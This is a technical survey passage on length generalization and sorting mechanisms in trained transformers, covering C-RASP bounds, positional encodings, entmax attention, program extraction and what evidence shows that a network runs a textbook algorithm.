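Veitsman and colleagues later used the same theory to predict in which of their copying and retrieval tasks transformers should generalize to longer inputs. They found that only some versions of the tasks with repeated tokens have a C-RASP program, so repetition alone does not determine whether a transformer should generalize.

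### How long the training lists must be

The theorem guarantees success from some length onward but does not give that length. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, prove that no algorithm can compute a sufficient length for C-RASP programs in general, even given the program's maximum size.

Their proof uses equations in whole numbers, such as $x \cdot y = z$. For any system of such equations, they build a C-RASP program that accepts a string only if the number of times each letter appears gives a solution, so the program accepts nothing if the system has no solution. Suppose we could calculate, for any program size, a length such that any two programs of that size that ever give different answers do so on some string up to that length. We could then tell whether the equations have a solution by comparing this program with one that rejects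 everything, on all strings up to that length. Mathematicians have known since the 1970s that no algorithm can do this for all equations.

The result already holds for programs with two levels of counting, which correspond to two-layer transformers. But it describes the worst case, and simpler programs have usable bounds. For programs with one level, Chen, Ma and Li (2025) found that the necessary length grows only polynomially with the largest constant in the program. Izzo, Nichani and Lee derived bounds for modified one- and two-layer transformers in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025).

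A bound also exists for transformers of any depth if all their calculations have fixed precision. Yang and colleagues show that the necessary length is at most exponential in the size of the program, and that some programs need exponential length. These transformers can't compare counts that grow without limit, so the bound doesn't cover finding the most frequent element in lists of any length.

Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, ask how many examples a model needs as well as how long they must be. For fixed-precision transformers without positional encodings, trained on $N$ random strings of up to $K$ tokens, they bound the error on longer strings by

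$$\text{error} \le \frac{\rho B}{N\, a(K)}$$

Here $\rho$ is a constant between 1 and 2, and $B$ increases with model size. The quantity $a(K)$ is a lower bound on the share of training strings long and varied enough to bring out all the behaviour that matters at greater lengths. If $K$ is below a threshold, $a(K)$ is zero and there is no guarantee, however many examples the model is trained on.

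One of their test tasks is to detect whether all 15 letters of an alphabet have appeared in a string. A random string of 15 letters contains them all about three times in a million, but a random string of 75 letters does so 92% of the time, which is about 300,000 times as often. Henry and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained ordinary transformers and tested them at five times the training length. With the same total number of training tokens, fewer but longer strings often gave better results.

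Sorting seems to work similarly, although these bounds don't directly apply to it. Single-stage sorters can handle runs of consecutive integers if their training lists are long enough to contain many small gaps. But we can't use the bounds to work out how long a particular model's training lists should be, because the constants in them are far too large for ordinary numerical precision.

### The choice of positional encoding

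An early comparison by Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues, *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023), included copying, reversal and sorting among its tasks. Huang, Yang and colleagues summarize it as showing that models without positional encodings generalized surprisingly well. Zhou and colleagues found that RoPE did worse than learned positions on counting and on finding the most frequent element, which they consider consistent with the 2023 comparison.

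Without positional encodings, longer lists do not introduce untrained position vectors, and the same weights define a procedure for inputs of any length. Sorting and finding a maximum do not need positional information, because the order of the input does not affect the result.

Causal attention also gives deeper models some information about order. A C-RASP program without positions can test whether one letter occurs before another, which is enough to copy distinct letters. In D B A C, the letters B, A and C all come after D, but only B has no other letter between it and D, so B comes next. Such a program has to compare many pairs of letters, whereas one that can refer to the previous token finds the next letter directly.

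Exact positions are harder to recover. A head that attends equally to all tokens so far gives a start token a weight of $1/i$ at position $i$. This weight falls by 0.009 between positions 10 and 11, but by only 0.0001 between positions 100 and 101. A model could use the weight to count in short lists but fail to tell neighboring positions apart in long ones.

Some tasks are therefore impossible under the theory. Huang, Yang and colleagues prove that no C-RASP program without positions can decide whether a string of identical letters has an even length. The task is easy if the program can distinguish odd from even positions. Guo and colleagues' results on copying long runs show a related problem in trained models.

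More recent work often mixes the two approaches. In *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025) use ALiBi, which favours nearby tokens, in half of the heads and no positional encoding in the other half. The ALiBi heads can find neighbours, while the others can search the whole list. This mixture did best with every attention method they tried, including ordinary softmax. It resembles the Hard-ALiBi encoding that worked best for Jelassi and colleagues.

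### Attention that gives some tokens no weight

Vasylenko and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether models generalize better if attention can ignore tokens completely. They replaced softmax with entmax, which turns a score $z_i$ into the weight

$$\big[(\alpha - 1)\,z_i - \tau\big]_+^{1/(\alpha-1)}$$

The subscript $+$ means that negative values become zero, and the threshold $\tau$ is the value that makes the weights add up to one. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, entmax approaches softmax.

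If $\alpha = 2$ and three tokens have scores of 2, 1.5 and 0, the threshold is 1.25 and the weights are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Adding a hundred more tokens with a score of 0 doesn't change these weights. With softmax, the first token's weight would drop from 0.57 to 0.07.

The experiments used $\alpha = 1.5$. An adaptive version also multiplies the scores by a length-dependent factor that each head learns separately. "Scaled softmax" is ordinary softmax with scores that grow with the logarithm of the length. All models trained on sequences of length 64, and the table shows the share of longer outputs that were entirely correct.

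| Task | Length | Softmax | Scaled softmax | Entmax | Adaptive entmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 128 | 100% | 100% | – | 100% |
| Copying | 1,024 | 99.4% | 99.6% | – | 99.4% |
| Copying | 4,096 | 85.5% | 95.8% | – | 86.6% |
| Reversal | 96 | 36.0% | 54.6% | 99.0% | 100% |
| Reversal | 128 | 0% | 0% | 86.0% | 99.8% |
| Reversal | 256 | 0% | 0% | 28.5% | 96.4% |
| Reversal | 512 | 0% | 0% | 0.2% | 56.7% |
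| Sorting | 128 | 0% | 0% | 99.3% | 100% |
| Sorting | 256 | 0% | 0% | 57.8% | 79.7% |
| Sorting | 512 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The published copying figures for plain entmax are identical to its reversal figures, which looks like a misprint, so the table leaves them out.

For reversal and sorting, the difference between adaptive entmax and softmax at length 128 is too large to be chance, which suggests that the spreading of attention causes much of softmax's failure. This evidence is less direct than evidence from sharpening a finished model's attention, because each model was trained with its own attention function and may have learned a different procedure. For copying, adaptive entmax does hardly better than softmax, so spreading seems to matter less.

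Vasylenko and colleagues' comparison doesn't establish their conclusion that tasks requiring precise ordering of the whole list, such as sorting and reversal, are inherently harder to extend than copying. Their reversal models had six layers, while the others had two. Their softmax models' complete failure to sort 128 numbers is also not typical of softmax models. Gatmiry and colleagues' softmax models, trained on lists of 16 numbers, sort lists of 256 almost perfectly. Those models had no positional encodings and sorted only distinct numbers, and either difference could have affected the result.

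### When training misses the short program

Under the RASP-L conjecture, training is likely to find a solution that generalizes, but for sorting it sometimes doesn't. The single-stage and two-stage models of Gatmiry and colleagues can differ only in their random seed, yet only the two-stage models extend to much longer lists. The variety of the training data can't explain a difference between seeds, and a median over 20 seeds can hide it.

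The single-stage solution is the one that fails, even though it needs one attention step, the same number as the one-line program for sorting.

A likely reason is that RASP-L treats finding a minimum as a single exact operation. Zhou and colleagues construct such operations by giving a key $k$ the score $-k$ for the current token $t$, plus twice the vocabulary size if $k$ is larger than $t$, and the softmax must be infinitely sharp. In the QK table of these scores, the jump from low to high comes at a different place in every row, so the table's rank is close to the number of possible values. A head that compares vectors of 64 entries can produce only tables of rank 64 or less, so with 256 values it has to approximate. An approximation can work for widely spaced numbers but fail to separate 102 from 103. By this account, the short program describes what the head does on most training lists,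 but RASP-L cannot express the errors that matter in long lists.

A counting program can sort lists with repeated values at every length, but Awasthi and Gupta's models trained on sorting alone almost always failed on lists of 100. The same architecture did far better when training included an auxiliary task and extra repeats, so the procedure the models learned depended on the training examples.

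Zhou and colleagues saw the same dependence. Their counting models did not generalize at all when every training sequence had the same length. A RASP-L program can add two numbers from the first digit to the last if each digit is labeled with its place, though the program is long. Models trained on random sums failed on longer sums in which a carry passes through every digit. They succeeded once the training data included long carries as often as short ones.

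The formal theory has similar exceptions. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) points to PARITY$_k$, a family of restricted parity tasks. Each task has a C-RASP program, but trained transformers fail to generalize even for small $k$. The paper suggests that they might succeed after an astronomically large number of examples, which is consistent with the theorem but of little use as a prediction.

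This makes the conjecture hard to refute. When a model fails on a task with a short program, one can always say the training data were not varied enough. Checking that would require knowing the shortest program that fits the data, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that finding it is probably infeasible. They also say they can't predict how far a model will generalize.

One way around the problem is to extract programs from trained transformers. Huang and colleagues did this and found that models that generalize to longer inputs often contain a simple RASP program. They expect extraction to fail for models that don't generalize, because such models probably rely on rules with no short program. Single-stage sorters would be a good test of this expectation. They fail on long lists, but their attention seems to follow the one-line program closely enough that a short approximate version might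 still count as a match on lists of 16.

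## Do these networks run textbook algorithms?

A textbook sorting algorithm follows exact steps, fixed in advance, that are guaranteed to put a list of any length in order, as long as any two elements can be compared. Selection sort, for example, finds the smallest element, moves it to the output, and repeats this with the rest. After $k$ rounds, the output contains the $k$ smallest elements in order, and the next round adds the smallest remaining element. This proves that the algorithm sorts every list, so nobody has to test it on samples.

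None of the trained sorting models comes with such a proof. They could still be following the same steps, and three standard algorithms look similar to procedures that researchers have found in trained networks:

| Algorithm | How it sorts | What it needs | Closest learned procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection sort | Repeatedly moves the smallest remaining element to the output | A way to compare two elements | Next-larger lookup |
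| Counting sort | Counts each value, then writes it that many times | A known range of whole numbers | The rank formula in Qi and Zhong's bidirectional model |
| Bubble sort | Goes through the list repeatedly, swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order | A way to compare two elements | Models trained to swap neighbours |

Counting sort is an exception to the guarantee because it works only for a fixed range of values, so a limited vocabulary alone doesn't rule out that a network runs a textbook algorithm. Counting sort also resembles the rank formula fairly closely. It can keep running totals of the counts, and the element of rank $k$ is then the first value whose total exceeds $k$. The rank formula finds the same element from the number of elements below each candidate, but it adds up curves instead of keeping counts.

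### Selection sort and a next-larger head on the same list

This example uses the list 4 9 2 6 and the invented scores from the section on distinct numbers. A value larger than the current token scores the negative of its distance from that token, and every other value scores −10.

| Output so far | Elements left in selection sort | Comparisons | Numbers the head scores | Attention on the right number | Next output |
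|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4 9 2 6 | 3 | 4 | 87% | 2 |
| 2 | 4 9 6 | 2 | 5 | 88% | 4 |
| 2 4 | 9 6 | 1 | 6 | 95% | 6 |
| 2 4 6 | 9 | 0 | 7 | 99% | 9 |

Selection sort and the attention head produce the same output when a list has no repeated values, but selection sort keeps track of which elements remain, while the head uses only the last number written. We can tell them apart by inserting a mistake into the output. If the list contains 2, 4, 6 and 9 and we make the output so far 2 6, selection sort writes 4 next because it is the smallest element left. The head writes 9, the smallest number above 6. They also handle repeated values differently. Given 4 4 2, selection sort produces 2 4 4 and the head produces 2 4.

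The head does more work in total than selection sort, which makes $n(n-1)/2$ comparisons. At each of $n$ steps, the head scores all $n$ input numbers and the numbers it has already written, for a total of $n^2 + n(n-1)/2$ scores. For 16 numbers, that is 376 scores against 120 comparisons. Merge sort, a faster textbook algorithm, needs at most 49 comparisons. But the head computes all the scores of one step in parallel, so it finishes after 16 steps, while an ordinary processor makes selection sort's comparisons one after another.

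### The argument that a network has learned selection sort

The usual case for such a claim has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The network is accurate on test lists.
2. Its weights contain the step that the algorithm needs.
3. Removing that step destroys the accuracy.
4. Therefore, the network runs the algorithm.

The first premise is easy to establish but is little evidence about untested lists. Daneshmand (2024), in *Provable optimal transport with transformers*, gives the example of GPT-4, which correctly sorts 2, 1, 4, 3. No number of such queries could verify that it can sort in general, because lists can be any length and contain any elements. Researchers can test every list if the vocabulary is small and the length is fixed, but this establishes the result only for those lists. Gatmiry and colleagues' single-stage sorters sort random lists of 16 perfectly but fail on longer ones.

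The evidence for the second premise is usually how a table looks. For a next-larger lookup over the numbers 0 to 50, the row for each current number $t$ must give $x$ a higher score than $y$ whenever $t < x < y$. That makes $\binom{51}{3} = 20{,}825$ requirements. A table can look right and still violate some of them, as the Urdshals' model does far from the diagonal.

Even a flawless table differs from the comparison step in selection sort. A programmer can give selection sort a new comparison rule and use it to sort words or dates. The network's order consists of learned entries for particular tokens, so if the vocabulary ends at 50, the table has no row for 51. This restricts what the network can sort, but it doesn't show that the procedure is of a different kind. A program that compares eight-bit numbers handles only 256 values, and we would still say that it sorts them.

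A further objection is that attention only approximates a choice. Selection sort picks the smallest element with certainty, while the head in the example gives it between 87% and 99% of the attention. However, the model outputs the token with the highest logit, so its answer is still definite. Similarly, the voltages in a digital circuit are never exactly at the levels that stand for 0 and 1, but engineers can rely on the circuit because they know the errors stay within a safe margin. A network is reliable in the same way only if its margin holds on every list in the claimed range. If the numbers are distinct and scores fall by exactly 1 per unit, the next number gets at least 63% of the attention on larger values, however many there are. Real tables are less regular, and with any fixed slope, enough copies of a competing number can together get more attention than the right one.

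The third premise is often true regardless of which algorithm the network runs. In a model with a single head, removing the head leaves a network that can't read the list, so any sorting procedure would fail. Deleting the first attention layer ruined all of Gatmiry and colleagues' two-layer models, whether or not they could sort long lists. It is much more informative to replace the component with the step it supposedly performs and check that the outputs stay the same.

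Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. The next-larger lookup satisfies them on lists of distinct numbers, and it isn't selection sort.

### Extracting programs from trained transformers

The strongest evidence for real algorithms comes from Huang and colleagues, who applied this kind of replacement to whole networks. They first translate a transformer into an equivalent program in a dialect of the RASP language. Each path information can take through the layers gets its own variable, which is readable because it has one entry per token or per position. The translation is exact if linear operations can replace layer normalization.

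This first program is usually far too long to understand. For the task of finding the most frequent character, a one-layer model with four heads becomes 56 lines, and a four-layer model with four heads becomes more than 16 million lines. The researchers therefore remove the parts that matter little, then try to replace the remaining tables and MLPs with simple standard operations, such as "the key equals the query". For this task, both programs shrink to the same three lines, which count the characters and output the most frequent one.

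Huang and colleagues trained the models on inputs of up to 50 tokens but required each program to match its model on at least 90% of random inputs of up to 150 tokens.

The sorting program looks up the next-larger number, and then an MLP turns the approximate attention weights into a nearly definite choice. In the example above, it would turn 88% on the 4 and 12% on the 6 into a clear choice of the 4. After the largest number, there is no larger number to find, so the head's attention spreads out, which causes the MLP to produce the end token. No standard operation could replace this MLP, so the researchers worked out what it does from twelve sample inputs.

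One of these sorting models has a single layer and a single head but can sort lists of up to 150 numbers, its entire vocabulary. Gatmiry and colleagues' one-head sorters failed on long lists, and two differences may explain why this model succeeds. Its vectors have 256 entries, more than the number of values, so the QK table can be as detailed as necessary. In the longest training lists, a third of the gaps between neighbouring values in sorted order are 1, so training included many close values. The model was less accurate at the training lengths (97.8%) than on longer lists (100%). Short lists have larger gaps, so these errors could be another case of the weakness McDougall found, but Huang and colleagues do not break them down.

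The other programs also match procedures that researchers had proposed. The program for copying distinct tokens is an induction head. The program for reversing them finds the current token in the input and writes the token before it, which is evidence that a trained transformer can reverse a list by content. For copying lists in which no pair of neighbouring tokens repeats, two models produced different programs, so the task alone doesn't determine the procedure.

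The researchers trained ten models per task, differing only in random seed, to see how much the results depend on chance. A model counts as generalizing if it is correct on more than 90% of inputs that are 101 to 150 tokens long.

| Task | Models that generalized | Models with an extracted program | Different programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent character | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Most frequent bit | 10 | 10 | 1 |
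| Most frequent bit in three interleaved sequences | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Counting up | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sorting distinct numbers | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Copying distinct tokens | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Copying with no repeated pair | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Reversing distinct tokens | 8 | 9 | 4 |

Sorting is among the most consistent tasks. All ten models reduced to the same structure, and their tables had an average correlation of 0.96.

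### Models that fail on longer inputs

In a separate comparison of different architectures and training stages, extraction worked for exactly the models that generalized. No model succeeded at copying lists of two repeated tokens, adding binary numbers, or deciding whether a list contains an even number of 1s. One copying model was 99.9% accurate at the training lengths after 1,400 steps, but extraction failed at that point and succeeded at the end of training.

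This pattern is partly due to the test. A program has to match the network on inputs of up to 150 tokens, so if a model breaks down after 50, the program also has to reproduce its mistakes. Huang and colleagues tested six models that were nearly perfect up to length 50 and poor beyond it. When a program only had to match the model at the training lengths, extraction became possible for three of the six. It still failed for the other three, although their answers at those lengths were almost all correct. A model can therefore be highly accurate even if its mechanism has no short program of this kind.

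The pattern also has exceptions in both directions. In the table, at least two models for interleaved sequences and one for reversal yielded programs although they did not generalize. In a separate test on 17 formal languages, extraction succeeded for only nine of the 14 models that generalized. It worked for brackets nested up to 2, 4 or 12 levels deep but failed for those nested up to 3. A model is unlikely to need a completely different kind of procedure for 3 levels, so the failure is probably due to the extraction method, which cannot handle models that depend on non-linear layer normalization.

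A successful extraction is good evidence that a short program describes most of what a network does. It doesn't prove correctness on rare lists, because the required match is only 90% and the test inputs are random. For sorting, the program also contains a learned table covering 150 numbers, so someone still has to check whether every row is in the right order.

### Models that sort by swapping neighbours

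A network can also learn to sort without being shown a sorted output. *Higher Embedding Dimension Creates a Stronger World Model* (Bhalla, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and receives rewards. The model is given the numbers 1 to 6, or 1 to 8, in a random order and swaps two neighbours at a time. It receives 1 point for the swap that sorts the list and loses 0.001 for each of the others. The tokens have no built-in numerical values, so the model has to learn their order from these rewards.

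The 475 models each had one causal attention head, and their vectors had from 2 to 128 entries. Swapping two neighbours that are in the wrong order always brings the list one step closer to being sorted, so a model that always makes such a swap sorts the list in the fewest possible steps. Bhalla and colleagues tested whether the models did this on all 720 orders of six numbers and all 40,320 orders of eight. Of the models with vectors longer than 16 entries, 99.2% were perfect on six numbers and 37.4% on eight.

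The successful models showed two patterns. The last position, the only one that can read the whole list, tends to give more attention to larger numbers, so its attention weights encode their order. The model then tends to swap the neighbours with the largest difference between their weights. For the list 3 2 4 1, bubble sort would start on the left by swapping 3 and 2, while a model that follows this rule would start with 4 and 1, the largest drop. Both methods swap neighbours, but the model uses the whole list to choose each swap.

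The match between this account and the models is far from complete:

| Measure, for accurate models | Six numbers | Eight numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that the attention row puts in the right order, with long vectors | 87% | 78% |
| Swaps that match the rule's first choice | 76.2% | 76.8% |
| Swaps that match one of the rule's first two choices | 94.0% | 92.5% |

Guessing would order half of the pairs correctly. The two figures for swaps are harder to judge, because each list has few correct swaps. If the encoded order were exact, a model that chose at random among the correct swaps would match the rule's first choice on 45% of six-number lists, and one of its first two choices on 82%. So the 76.2% match with the first choice is reasonably strong evidence for the rule, but the 94.0% match with the first two adds less than it seems to.

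A model that swaps correctly on all 720 lists also can't be relying only on a row that misplaces about two pairs in fifteen. It must have other information or use the row in a more complicated way. Bhalla and colleagues did not alter the attention weights to test whether the swaps would change. They did find that the two patterns kept getting clearer at vector lengths well beyond the point where accuracy stopped improving. On six numbers, models with vectors of about 6 entries were already nearly perfect, while the patterns became clearer up to about 30 entries. Equally accurate models can therefore fit the same explanation to different degrees.

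### Sorting as a matching problem

Optimal transport is the problem of moving one set of points onto another at the lowest total cost. Sorting is a special case. Suppose we have to assign $n$ numbers to $n$ places with positions $y_1 < y_2 < \ldots < y_n$, and putting $x$ in place $j$ costs $(x-y_j)^2$. If $a < b$ are two of the numbers and $i < j$ are two places, putting them in the wrong order costs more by

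$$2\,(b-a)(y_j-y_i)$$

which is always positive. For the numbers 2 and 7 and places at 1 and 2, the sorted assignment costs $1 + 25 = 26$ and the reverse costs $0 + 36 = 36$. The cheapest assignment therefore puts the whole list in order. People normally use this connection the other way round, because sorting takes about $n \log n$ steps and general transport problems take about $n^3 \log n$. *Differentiable Ranks and Sorting using Optimal Transport* (2019) instead defines sorting as a by-product of solving the transport problem.

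Daneshmand (2026), in *In-Context Learning for Discrete Optimal Transport*, proves that a transformer can solve this problem approximately for lists of any length without changing its weights. The method allows a number to be divided among several places and adds a term of strength $\lambda$ that favours spreading it out. The best division then has the form

$$P_{ij} = \exp\!\left(\frac{-(x_i-y_j)^2 + u_i + v_j}{\lambda} - 1\right)$$

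with one adjustable quantity $u_i$ for each number and one $v_j$ for each place. If a number's shares add up to too little, the procedure raises its $u_i$, and if they add up to too much, it lowers it. It treats the places in the same way. This is gradient descent, a standard optimization method. Softmax already takes exponentials of scores, so attention is well suited to the calculation. Each layer carries out one round, with one head updating the $u_i$ and another the $v_j$. The input also has to contain extra entries, such as the squares of the numbers and blank space for storing these quantities.

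After $\ell$ layers, the error is at most proportional to

$$\frac{\sqrt{n}\; e^{1/\lambda}}{\sqrt{\ell}}$$

according to the informal version of the theorem that Daneshmand gives. Halving the error takes four times as many layers, and so does keeping it constant for a list four times as long. The 2024 preprint had $n^{3/2}$ in place of $\sqrt{n}$, which would require 64 times as many layers for the longer list. In the preprint's convergence proof, the step size also depends on $n$ although it is one of the weights, while the 2026 theorem claims weights that are independent of $n$.

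The guarantee is weakest when the sorting should be most precise. It concerns the spread-out solution, which approaches a true sorted order only as $\lambda$ approaches zero, and the factor $e^{1/\lambda}$ then becomes enormous. At $\lambda = 0.005$, the value in the preprint's experiments, the factor is about $10^{87}$, so the bound is of no practical use there. The construction works much better than the bound guarantees. With weights set by hand and attention read from layer 2,000, Daneshmand's network turned the list 0.5, 0.75, 0.25, 0 into 0.018, 0.24, 0.50, 0.73. It also sorted a shuffled list of the eight multiples of 1/8 from 0 to 7/8, with no output off by more than 0.035.

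Unlike the token-based models, this network accepts fractions and lists of different lengths, but its outputs are weighted averages, so it can return 0.73 when the list contains 0.75. It also needs far more steps than Sinkhorn's algorithm, a standard method for the same problem. Cutting the error tenfold takes a hundred times as many layers under the theorem, while Sinkhorn's algorithm needs only a fixed number of extra rounds.

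The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Daneshmand trained a transformer on sets of seven points and found that it also gave good approximations for nine. In the preprint's version of this experiment, with 20 layers, the attention maps gradually sharpened towards the right assignment, as they should if the network is running gradient descent. Without the extra input entries, the result was much worse. These comparisons rely on plots, and many iterative procedures would produce a similar sharpening.

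### What each claim requires

"The network has learned to sort" can mean several things, and each needs its own evidence:

| Claim about a network | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| It is accurate on the training distribution | Sequence accuracy on new random lists of the same kind |
| It is correct on every list within stated limits | A test of all those lists, or a proof that covers them |
| Its weights contain a step of the algorithm | Tables with the right order in every relevant row and a large enough margin |
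| It relies on that step | Interventions that change the output as predicted, and correct predictions of its mistakes |
| A program describes its behaviour | The same outputs from both on rare and difficult lists as well as random ones |
| It implements the algorithm within stated limits | All of the above, and a match between the intermediate states of the two, tested by changing those states |

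A network can meet a later requirement without meeting an earlier one. The best six-number models of Bhalla and colleagues are correct on every possible list, but the proposed mechanism describes them only roughly. A short program can also describe a network that makes mistakes, if the program makes the same mistakes. Compact proofs can support the second claim.

The last claim depends on naming the right algorithm. The intermediate state of selection sort is the set of elements that remain, while the intermediate state of the next-larger lookup is the last number written. If a model sorting the list 4 9 2 6 is given 2 6 as its output so far, selection sort would write 4 next, because it is the smallest element that remains, and the lookup would write 9, the next number larger than 6. A model that continues with 9 is therefore following the lookup, not selection sort.

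A claim about lists of every length would require a proof, because tests can cover only some lengths. Daneshmand proves such a claim for a transformer with hand-chosen weights, but the proof guarantees only approximate sorting.
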